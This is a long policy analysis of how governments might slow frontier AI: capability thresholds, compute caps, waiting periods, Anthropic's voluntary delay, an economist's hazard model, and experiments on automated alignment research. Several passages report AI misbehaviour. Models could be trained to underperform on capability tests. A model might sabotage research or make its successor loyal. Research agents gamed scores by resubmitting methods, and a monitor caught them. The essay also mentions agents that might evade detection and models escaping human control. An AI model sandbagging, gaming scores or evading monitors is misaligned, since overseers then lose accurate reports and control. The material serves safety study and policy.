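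Advocates of a limit can reply that this ignorance is the reason to have one. People have studied models with a loss of 0.76 and know something about how they behave, but nobody has studied a model with a loss well below that. A cautious industry could set the first limit just below the loss of the best model that outsiders have examined. This would only require loss to rank models in roughly the right order.

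This is a good argument for examining each model before building the next one. It does not by itself justify stopping at a particular value, because it applied equally when GPT-2 was the best model, and few people now think that developers should have stopped there. The case for stopping now has to include the claim that new abilities, added to what models can already do, are more likely to cause a catastrophe than they were then, which is a claim about the danger.

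### A speed limit on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers much of what perplexity misses because it scores models after all their training. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests by estimating a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit the results. Epoch AI can then compare models that were run on different tests, and the scale keeps working when old tests become too easy.

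According to Ivanov, Epoch estimates that the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year. A government could roughly halve that pace by setting a speed limit of, for example, eight points a year. Unlike Pachocki's rule, a speed limit never stops progress completely, so nobody has to decide when it is safe to start again.

A slowdown of a few months would be hard to see on the index. Three months of ordinary progress is about four points. If, for illustration, each score could be wrong by two points in either direction, errors in the first and last scores could hide a complete three-month halt or make normal progress look like one. The same errors would matter much less over two years. Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can follow the loss during training and stop the run before it crosses a limit. An index score is available only after the model exists, when somebody may already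 have stolen the model or used it for research.

The index also averages over many skills. A model could gain six points in a year by becoming slightly better at everything, or much better at hacking and no better at anything else. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar index that concentrates on risky skills, such as automating AI research. That would be more relevant, but whoever picked the skills and their weights would need a view about where the danger comes from.

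The group would use the index only to adjust its limits on research inputs. An error in one score would then matter less, because no company would break the law just by finishing a model that scores higher than expected. Auditors would also need to see results for unreleased models, or a company could meet the target by not releasing its best model.

### When a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Companies have spent years trying to lower their models' loss, so they have had little reason to fake a high loss, but a cap on measured capability would give them a reason to do so.

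Faking a high loss is technically easy. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%. Its developer could add a step that flattens these probabilities to 75% and 25%, which raises the loss on that token from 0.11 to 0.29. The correct token still comes first, so always picking the most likely token would produce the same text. Ivanov offers a more extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens that occur a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise.

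An auditor with access to the model could easily find and undo the flattening. Moving work from one stage of training to another would be harder to catch. A company could end pretraining early, record a loss above the limit and teach the model the rest in what it called post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between the stages. A workable rule would have to specify when to measure the loss, and would need updating whenever companies changed how they train models.

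Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman says it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could deliberately raise perplexity on a particular dataset, but he thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives. He may well be right, since companies can game an index of public tests with less effort, by leaving out training that would help on certain tests or by teaching a model to fail them.

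The AI Futures Project proposes three ways to protect a capability index: keeping some tests private, having AI auditors search a company's research for signs that it trained a model to underperform, and briefly training the model on the kind of task it failed. Brief training works as a check because a model that already has an ability usually recovers it after a little practice, while one that lacks it needs much more. An auditor could run the same check on a model with a suspiciously high loss.

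If the government counts each company's allowance from its score on the day a speed limit begins, companies will hurry to finish their strongest models by then. Announcing the limit could therefore speed up development for several months.

### The judgement behind the threshold

The people who choose a capability limit need some idea of the danger, even though an inspector can enforce the limit without one. Legislators who set an alcohol limit for drivers can look up how often people crash at each blood alcohol level, but nobody has a similar curve relating loss to catastrophes. At the recent rate of progress, lowering the limit from 0.70 to 0.65 would postpone the stop by about four months, so anyone choosing between the two is deciding whether four more months of progress are worth the added danger. The limit would also treat MAI-2 and Sol alike, since their base models are about equally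 strong, even if one of them had much weaker safeguards.

A judgement about one threshold is easier to accept than a new one about every company every month, because people make it once, in public, and it applies to everybody. They can also agree on the threshold without agreeing on the danger, just as people with very different fears of car accidents accept the same speed limit.

Deciding whether to resume development raises the same problem. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's milestone partly avoids this because testers can check a monitoring method directly, but like other narrow conditions, it doesn't cover dangers that the monitors can't detect.

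Stein-Perlman also objects that a limit on finished models, even with a perfect score and a well-chosen threshold, leaves researchers free to look for better training methods on smaller ones. A company could collect these discoveries for a year and then far exceed the old limit in a single training run once the rule allowed it. If China stole the discoveries first, the slowdown would probably end at once. He would rather restrict the research itself, through caps on compute or a delay before companies use new models. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough, and would begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

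## Limits on compute and on the use of AI in AI research

Frontier AI research depends on chips and, increasingly, on work done by AI models, and a government could restrict either. An inspector would then check how many chip-hours a company spent on research, or which model wrote a piece of training code. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on these facts. The resulting delay in dangerous capabilities is harder to estimate, because research progress does not fall in proportion to the number of chips a company loses.

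### Caps on research compute

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts three uses of chips as research compute: running experiments, running AI agents as researchers, and the final training runs of frontier models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total research compute over taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. The cap is meant to slow algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that get more capability out of the same chips, because much of that research would continue during a pause in training runs.

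The LessWrong post estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, takeoff (the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development) would last about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, halving research compute would make takeoff about 1.7 times as long. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so halving compute would extend it to about 31 months, a delay of 13 months.

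Past trends suggest a much smaller effect. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving a company's compute would set it back by only about three months. This figure is probably lower partly because the trend comes from years in which every company's stock of chips grew quickly. A company with half as many chips could soon catch up with where it would have been, but a takeoff might be over before it did.

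The same cut could therefore delay progress by three months or by more than a year. The delay also depends on how long the cap lasts. If halving the chips makes research 1.7 times slower, each month under the cap brings about 0.6 months of ordinary progress, so a six-month cap delays progress by only about two and a half months.

A government could also limit how fast the total supply of compute grows. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. A horizon that would have doubled every four months would instead double every eight, so a year of progress would take two years. The paper assumes that better algorithms require more compute for experiments, and describes this assumption as contestable. The model therefore excludes the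 case that most worries many advocates of pacing, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without additional chips.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's compute minimums restrict research indirectly. With 70% of a company's chips used to serve customers and 25% used for safety research, 5% is left for making models more capable. The group assumes the safety research would also produce capability gains worth about as much as another 5%.

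In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, capabilities research takes 64% of a developer's compute. Cutting that to an effective 10% would shrink it more than sixfold. On the LessWrong estimate, this would make takeoff about four times as long, roughly six years instead of 18 months. The United States could not sustain this alone without losing its lead, so a government that wanted a delay of only a few months could set much less strict minimums or lift them early.

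Companies can keep earning money from their chips under this rule, which makes it easier to accept than a ban on training. But a company that doubles its stock of chips can also double the amount it uses for capabilities research while obeying the same percentages. A cap in chip-hours would avoid this, as would raising the minimums from time to time.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models may help with research, without limiting the number of chips. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project's option of allowing only older models works the same way, with a wait of perhaps nine months.

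During the wait, researchers go on using the previous model. They lose only the extra help that the new one would have given:

progress lost = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model).

Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, but the company waits 14 days before using it. During the wait, the company does research that would have taken seven days with the new model, so its next model arrives seven days late. If that model doubles the speed again, another 14-day wait adds another seven days of delay. The company is two weeks behind after two such models and four weeks behind after four.

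The AI Futures Project uses a far more detailed model of AI progress, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The group compares when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a rule, using a wide range of assumptions because nobody knows how much AI will speed up research. Lifland reports the median delays.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
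|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The delay to the later milestone is longer because more generations of models have had to wait by then.

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, each being the middle of a wide distribution. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. No such law existed in December 2026, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. A start in January is therefore very unlikely. A wait that begins later will cover fewer generations of models and gain less.

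The delay also depends on how much AI speeds up research. If each new model made research only 5% faster, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about four days per model. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since the rule slows progress most when it is fastest and most dangerous. Anyone who thinks recursive self-improvement is mostly hype should expect the rule to cause very little delay, and so has less reason to oppose it.

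A rule about the age of models would allow faster progress at first than minimum shares would, and slower progress later, when advocates think the time is worth more. It would also delay a model's chance to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to it. Companies would probably sell new models to the public before using them in their own research, which would give everyone else more warning of what AI can do.

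### Why six weeks can gain only two or three days

Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run is three times as long as a 14-day wait, but it gains far less in the same modelling, partly because the delay happens only once while the wait applies to each new model.

Research also continues while a training run is delayed. If Anthropic postpones a run from November to January, its staff can spend those two months looking for better training methods and use whatever they find in the run. The chips reserved for the run can do other work until it starts. The resulting model will arrive late, but it will probably be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, and the models after it may hardly be late at all.

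AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions under which a restriction on training compute would lead to rapid progress afterwards: somebody lifts or evades the restriction suddenly, and progress can catch up with where it would have been. Both conditions are easy to meet when a company only delays the start of one training run. They would be harder to meet if the company had also stopped its experiments, because it would have fewer discoveries to use in the next run.

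The six weeks were still of some use because they gave Anthropic time to improve its security. A company can fix a weakness in its network in that time whether or not AI progress slows down.

### What Anthropic promised and what it only proposed

Amodei's essay of 30 November contains both proposals for legislation and steps that Anthropic is taking by itself, and some headlines did not distinguish between them. He describes the voluntary steps as a start towards following the proposed framework, which Anthropic hopes to formalise over time.

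The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" and covers research to develop future models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic can still use models it has found safe for internal use in security and safety work during the wait. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time but has not committed to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry.

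The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic to postpone the pretraining run, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

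The longer wait and the power to block a model are only proposals for legislation. Neither the voluntary steps nor the five legislative principles include the cap on research compute that Lifland prefers.

### Ways round the rules

The most obvious way to evade an input limit is to call capabilities research something else. A better method of filtering training data, for example, might make a model both safer and more capable, and the company knows much better than an inspector which of these it intended. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two.

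The group would make companies publish the code and results of any research they count towards the safety minimum. A company that used those chips for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, and would not have to decide its purpose. But staff may avoid using their best code in safety experiments if they have to reveal it, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Auditors could let companies keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture, and the government would raise the minimum once the arrangement worked. Publication also shares any discoveries with Chinese companies, so a government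 worried about its lead may prefer the group's alternative, in which auditors privately check the purpose of the research and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

Companies can also get more out of the chips they are still allowed to use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. This suggests that a fixed limit would block more of them over time, but Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

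Rules that limit the size of a single experiment have a serious weakness, since a company can make many useful discoveries with small ones. A cap on a company's total research compute also limits how many small experiments it can run. But a company that learned to run its AI researchers on half the chips could run twice as many within the same cap. The AI Futures Project's capability index could reveal this, and the government could then tighten the cap.

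A narrow rule would also encourage companies to shift work to whatever it doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some methods outside pretraining and post-training use a lot of compute and directly affect what a model can do. One is distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. Some kinds of training also produce much larger gains than others from the same number of chips. A company under a limit on pretraining would therefore move its chips to reasoning training or distillation, and might lose very little. Counting all research compute together closes most of this loophole.

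A limit on using AI in research also has to separate research use from customer use. An outside firm could pay for access to a model, use it to generate and grade training data, and sell the data back to the developer. In the developer's records, the firm would look like an ordinary customer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers. Companies could also produce a large stock of training data just before a limit took effect. The group acknowledges that this is one of the main pitfalls even of a complete pause.

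The hardest question for a waiting period is which models count as new. Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide what is significant. Suppose a company updates its model ten times in a few months and each update makes research 5% faster. No single update looks significant, but together they make research about 63% faster. Lifland's estimates assume that every increment has to wait, so a rule that exempted such updates would gain less than he projects.

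A rule based on a model's age is harder to evade in this way. If no model may be used for AI research until nine months after it finished training, each update has its own nine-month wait, and nobody has to judge how much better it is. Companies would need to keep older versions running for their researchers, which would be inconvenient but not technically difficult.

Inspectors would still have to decide which uses count as AI research. Using a model to rewrite a training program clearly counts, but using one to fix a fault in software shared by several departments may not. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction after some trial and error. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Anthropic's 14-day rule has such an exemption, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic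 decides what qualifies.

### Checking the rule and checking the delay

To check that a company devotes a minimum share of its compute to customers, an auditor could start from the number of chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a 70% minimum requires 50.4 million for customers. The auditor can compare that figure with records of what customers used and paid for. Hiding even 1% of the total would mean falsifying records for 720,000 chip-hours, and somebody on the staff would probably know. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might even be enough if the penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies. These checks would not work for chips the auditor didn't know about, which are a much bigger worry in a rival country than in an American company.

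To verify a waiting period, an auditor would need a log of every job that used the new model and the date the model finished training. Anthropic's experiment lacks these records. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log. Outsiders also did not see the original date for the pretraining run. There is some evidence that the run was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk.

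A law could close these gaps in one company's voluntary promise, but it would have to give auditors better access than they have now. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but thezvi says the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Auditors could use AI models to read the most sensitive records, since the company could erase the models' memory afterwards.

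Showing that a company obeyed the rule is easier than showing how much time the rule gained. Public models can mislead auditors about how fast a company is progressing. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration at Anthropic became hard to deny only when METR included internal models. Even with results for internal models, auditors would have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without the rule.

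METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the company made as much progress in its first year under a new rule as it used to make in 18 months, the delay caused by the rule would depend on how fast the company would otherwise have moved. The delay would be three months if it would have moved at twice the old pace, six months at three times, and zero at 1.3 times. The company could have complied fully in all three cases, so compliance records would not show how long the delay was.

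A government can probably delay frontier AI by a few months without measuring the danger. It would need to combine a cap on research compute with a long enough waiting period before companies may use a new model in research, and tighten both if models improve too quickly. If a company used a new model in research on the tenth day of a 60-day wait, the government could fine it, and the usage log would be enough evidence in court. But the government could not guarantee in advance that the wait would delay progress by two months rather than two weeks.

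## How much a few months of safety research lowers the danger

Delaying frontier AI makes it safer only if people use the extra months to make later models less dangerous. How much they can do depends on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers that danger. Nobody has measured it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of a slowdown that shows how much difference safety productivity makes, though not what its value is.

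The model covers the 18-month takeoff in the AI Futures Project's worked example. The takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering, and "catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of human control.

### Two sources of danger

Some of the danger comes from operating a model, which has another chance to escape control every month it runs. Gan calls this state hazard, and it accumulates with time. The rest, step hazard, comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes.

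Slowing down therefore has a drawback even if everybody complies. A company that spreads the same progress over more months faces the same total step hazard but more state hazard, because it runs each dangerous model for longer. During a pause, it faces no step hazard but still faces state hazard, because it keeps running its current model. In Gan's scenario, compute minimums that stretch takeoff from 18 to 30 months raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80% if safety research achieves nothing.

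Safety knowledge works against both hazards. It includes methods for aligning models, examining their inner workings and testing them. Gan treats it as a stock that grows with research and protects every later model. The hazard at any moment is

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. When *S* is zero, e^(−*S*) is 1 and there is no protection. Each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard, whatever it was before.

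This last feature is an assumption. It implies that a month of research removes a fixed share of the danger and that the same knowledge works equally well against both hazards. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from one unsolved problem, such as detecting a model that hides its aims, might instead expect *S* to stay near zero for years and then jump.

### A three-month pause in numbers

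To put numbers into the model, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's guess that caps on risk could lower the danger from 75% to about 40%. He treats the improvement as if it came from a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute. To produce that improvement, *S* would have to grow by 0.086 a month, which means each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He calls this the fitted productivity.

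For a pause of *m* months at the start of takeoff, his equation gives

total hazard = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−0.086*m*)) ÷ 0.086 + 1.386 × e^(−0.086*m*).

The first term is the hazard of running the current model during the pause, which is small because models at the start of takeoff are far less dangerous than those at the end. The second term is the hazard of the takeoff that follows. Without a pause, this second hazard would be 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability. The knowledge gained during the pause reduces it.

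Gan solves this equation only for 12 months, but it can also be solved for three. Then e^(−0.258) is about 0.772, the first term is 0.006 and the second is 1.071. The total is 1.077, so three months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 1 − e^(−1.077), or about 66%.

The same calculation gives these results for other levels of productivity and for a lower starting risk. In the earlier illustration, a three-month pause was worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least half a percentage point. The last column shows how high the danger would have to be for the pause to do that. None of these figures is Gan's own.

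| Productivity of safety research | Risk after the pause if it was 75% | Risk after the pause if it was 10% | Lowest starting risk at which the pause breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 65.9% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Half of fitted | 70.6% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| One tenth of fitted | 74.3% | 9.8% | 29% |
| Zero | 75.2% | 10.05% | Never |

In this model, the share of the total hazard that a pause removes depends heavily on how productive safety research is, but not on the initial level of danger. At the fitted productivity, the pause removes about 22% of the hazard whether the danger starts at 75% or 10%. At half that productivity it removes 12%, and at a tenth it removes only 2%.

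Whether an adviser supports the pause can depend more on how productive they think safety research is than on how high they think the danger is. Two advisers who put the danger at 75% and 10% would both support the pause if they accepted the fitted productivity. But if both put the danger at 10% and one thought safety research was only a tenth as productive, they would disagree about the pause, because that adviser would expect it to lower the danger by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2.1. In practice, many people who think the danger is very high do so because they expect alignment research to make little progress, so they would also expect a few months of it to do little good.

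Citing the 66% figure as evidence that a pause would work is circular, because the fitted productivity comes from a guess that extra time, used well, could nearly halve the risk. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the equation would give a productivity less than half as high. The group's 40% also assumes that caps on risk would make companies withdraw misaligned models and choose safer designs, but Gan credits the whole improvement to a year of ordinary research, which may overstate what research alone can do.

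The effect of a pause also depends heavily on how the company uses its chips. Gan assumes that half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated compute, because researchers learn a lot by studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute they get. If the company moved all its capabilities compute into safety research, that research would go a little over twice as fast as usual, and a three-month pause would lower the danger from 75% to about 55%. If it used all its chips to serve customers, as in the simplest kind of pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, safety research would go half as fast as usual and the danger would fall only to 71%.

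### Promising to limit both danger and delay

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to keep any stage of progress from arriving more than 12 months late. The delay is limited because a longer one might let a rival catch up. His cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, which makes the total monthly hazard 0.049.

By the end of takeoff, a model without any protection would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, which would make a catastrophe within a month about 94% likely. Cutting the hazard 57-fold requires *S* to reach 4.05, or nearly six halvings. Even if the company used every chip for safety research, *S* would grow by at most 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so reaching 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months. Takeoff can last at most 30 months (the original 18 plus the permitted 12), so no policy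 can keep both promises if safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value.

That minimum is generous, because a company that used every chip for safety research would never build the stronger models. Gan therefore also describes a workable policy, in which the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path exactly a year late. He assumes its stock of chips doubles every six months, so after that year it has four times as many and needs only 12.5% of them for capabilities research, down from 50%. It uses the rest for safety. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The probability of catastrophe is about 8% at that threshold and 2% at the fitted value. Nobody knows whether some other policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and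 0.69 times the fitted value.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get over five years. The loss is small because AI services become so much more valuable towards the end. He doesn't consider how a company with no customers would pay for its chips. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted value, 7.5 months of research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%.

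A few months would not be enough for a promise this strict. If the government allowed a delay of only three months, the same formulas would give a minimum productivity of 0.82 times the fitted value. Gan's policy would need 1.11 times the fitted value, so it would work only if safety research were more productive than the optimistic guess behind the model.

Gan's thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when the starting danger is lower, because he lowers the cap in the same proportion. If the danger at full speed were 10%, his cap would be 0.0037 a month instead of 0.049. A government that kept the cap at 0.049 could then meet it much more easily. The thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59 if takeoff lasts three years.

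Gan assumes that companies follow the rules, and he models the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit. A real rival might speed up, slow down too, or steal the leader's models, and each of these would change how much delay the government could accept.

### Certain dates or a certain level of danger

Suppose a government begins a slowdown and safety research turns out to be less productive than expected. If the government has fixed the share of compute that companies may use for capabilities, stronger models still arrive on schedule, but they are more dangerous than expected. If it has capped the hazard, companies have to wait until safety knowledge catches up. The cap that causes a 12-month delay at the fitted productivity causes a 25-month delay at half that productivity and a 52-month delay at a quarter. In either of those last two cases, a government with a 12-month lead would have to abandon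 the cap or lose its lead.

Gan also compares rules that cause the same delay. In the table, every rule but one delays progress by up to 12 months, and the danger at full speed is always 75%. The figures show how much each rule lowers the danger, in percentage points, and a negative figure means that the danger rises.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
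| Pause, with capabilities compute moved to safety research | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| More compute for safety research, taken from customers (no delay) | 29.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Cap on the hazard | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |

Since the inputs are guesses, the ranking of the rules matters more than the exact figures. Moving compute from customers to safety research lowers the danger more than a year-long pause that leaves safety research without compute, and it causes no delay. Most of the benefit in this model comes from the research. A government worried about its lead could therefore require more safety research before it slows anything down.

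The last two rules do badly because they add most of their delay near the end of takeoff, when just running the current model is already very dangerous. If safety research is weak, the company spends extra months running a dangerous model and learns little. This counts against long waiting periods, but the result depends heavily on Gan's assumption in the main scenario that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the danger continues afterwards, late safety research has more time to reduce it. In one such version, a year's delay from the rule about older models lowers the danger by almost 30 points instead of 7.

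The chips for extra safety research have to come from another use. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan compares taking them from customers with taking them from capabilities research. The better choice depends partly on whether customers could immediately use chips that capabilities research gave up. If they could, his baseline favours taking the chips from customers, because delaying better models would then be a large loss. But it favours taking them from capabilities research when research uses more than 64% of a company's compute. According to the paper, one frontier company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, taking chips from capabilities research would sacrifice less.

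### Whether to pause early or late

An extra month of safety research makes the rest of takeoff safer, but the company runs its current model for a month longer. For a short pause, Gan writes the benefit of each month as

hazard removed = knowledge gained × hazard still to come − hazard of running the current model.

At the start of takeoff, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks later because less danger is left to prevent and the current model is more dangerous to run, and it becomes negative shortly before month 16. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, so a government that waited for the situation to become frightening could easily wait too long.

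There are two good reasons to pause later. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what people learn from them is more likely to apply to the models that follow. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which capabilities compute goes to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the end, the best time is month 2, but this is barely better than pausing immediately. When he assumes both, the best time is month 9, which lowers the danger by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

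*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that preparation is most useful in a "critical window", when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can study the problem directly. A six-month pause that ends before this window only makes it start later. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during the pause, so progress may be unusually fast afterwards. If this catch-up happens inside the window, developers will have less time there than if they had never paused. The essay therefore recommends a slowdown that begins before the window, lasts through it, and can become stricter or looser as people learn more.

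In Gan's model, if compute keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, the catch-up afterwards lowers the danger by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company passes through the most dangerous stage more quickly. This result depends on the assumption that rushing from one model to the next is no more dangerous than taking the same step slowly, and Gan acknowledges that it could reverse otherwise. Most advocates of a slowdown believe that rushing is more dangerous, so they should give this result little weight.

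The main disagreement about timing is whether what researchers learn early stays useful for later models. If they spend three months improving ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, and the next generation reasons in a form nobody can read, most of that work is wasted. A repair to a company's network is more likely to stay useful whatever model the company builds next, so an early pause is easier to justify for security than for alignment. The AI Futures Project, which generally prefers to gain time late, accepts that more time with weaker models might be better when protection against theft is poor, because competitors would have less to steal or copy.

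All of this concerns when to pause during takeoff. A pause before AI fully automates software engineering would come earlier than any that Gan considers, so researchers would have weaker models to study. What they learned would also have to remain valid through more changes before the most dangerous models arrived.

### What experiments show about safety productivity

Safety research can fix some faults, and AI can now do part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small downloadable model for about half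 an hour, and used the results to choose what to try next.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed. They rejected methods that noticeably harmed the model's general abilities, and did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model. The agents improved all ten behaviours, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

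For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 an hour for the people. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%.

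The comparison favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. Some of the agents' high scores will have been luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In Anthropic's comparison, the best automated method for deception beat the best human one by only 20%. The human participants may also not have been the strongest people in the field.

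The agents sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those results. They warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the prospect of using weaker models to align stronger ones. But it shows only that AI can quickly reproduce most of what a company already achieves, whereas a slowdown is supposed to give people time to solve problems that companies cannot yet solve.

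None of these results can be turned into a value for safety productivity, because nobody knows how much of the danger comes from the faults the tests measure. If all of it came from deception of the kind in the study, and closing 85% of the gap removed 85% of the hazard, *S* would rise by 1.9, as much as from 22 months of research at Gan's fitted productivity. If only a tenth of the danger came from such deception, the same success would remove 8.5% of the hazard, about as much as one month of research. If the training mainly taught models to do well on tests, the hazard might not fall at all.

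The study also covers the easier part of the work. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already know how to test for, and an agent needs a score to improve. The most feared faults may be rare, or may appear only when a stronger model works on its own for days. Testing one fix could then take days instead of half an hour. The researchers therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability even if AI automates both. They also didn't check whether the improvements last when a company trains the model further on other tasks.

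Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier study of a problem closer to the one a slowdown is meant to solve. Anthropic had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people might one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The agents again outperformed human researchers. This too is evidence that AI can speed up safety research, but not that a month of such research removes 8%, or even 1%, of the danger.

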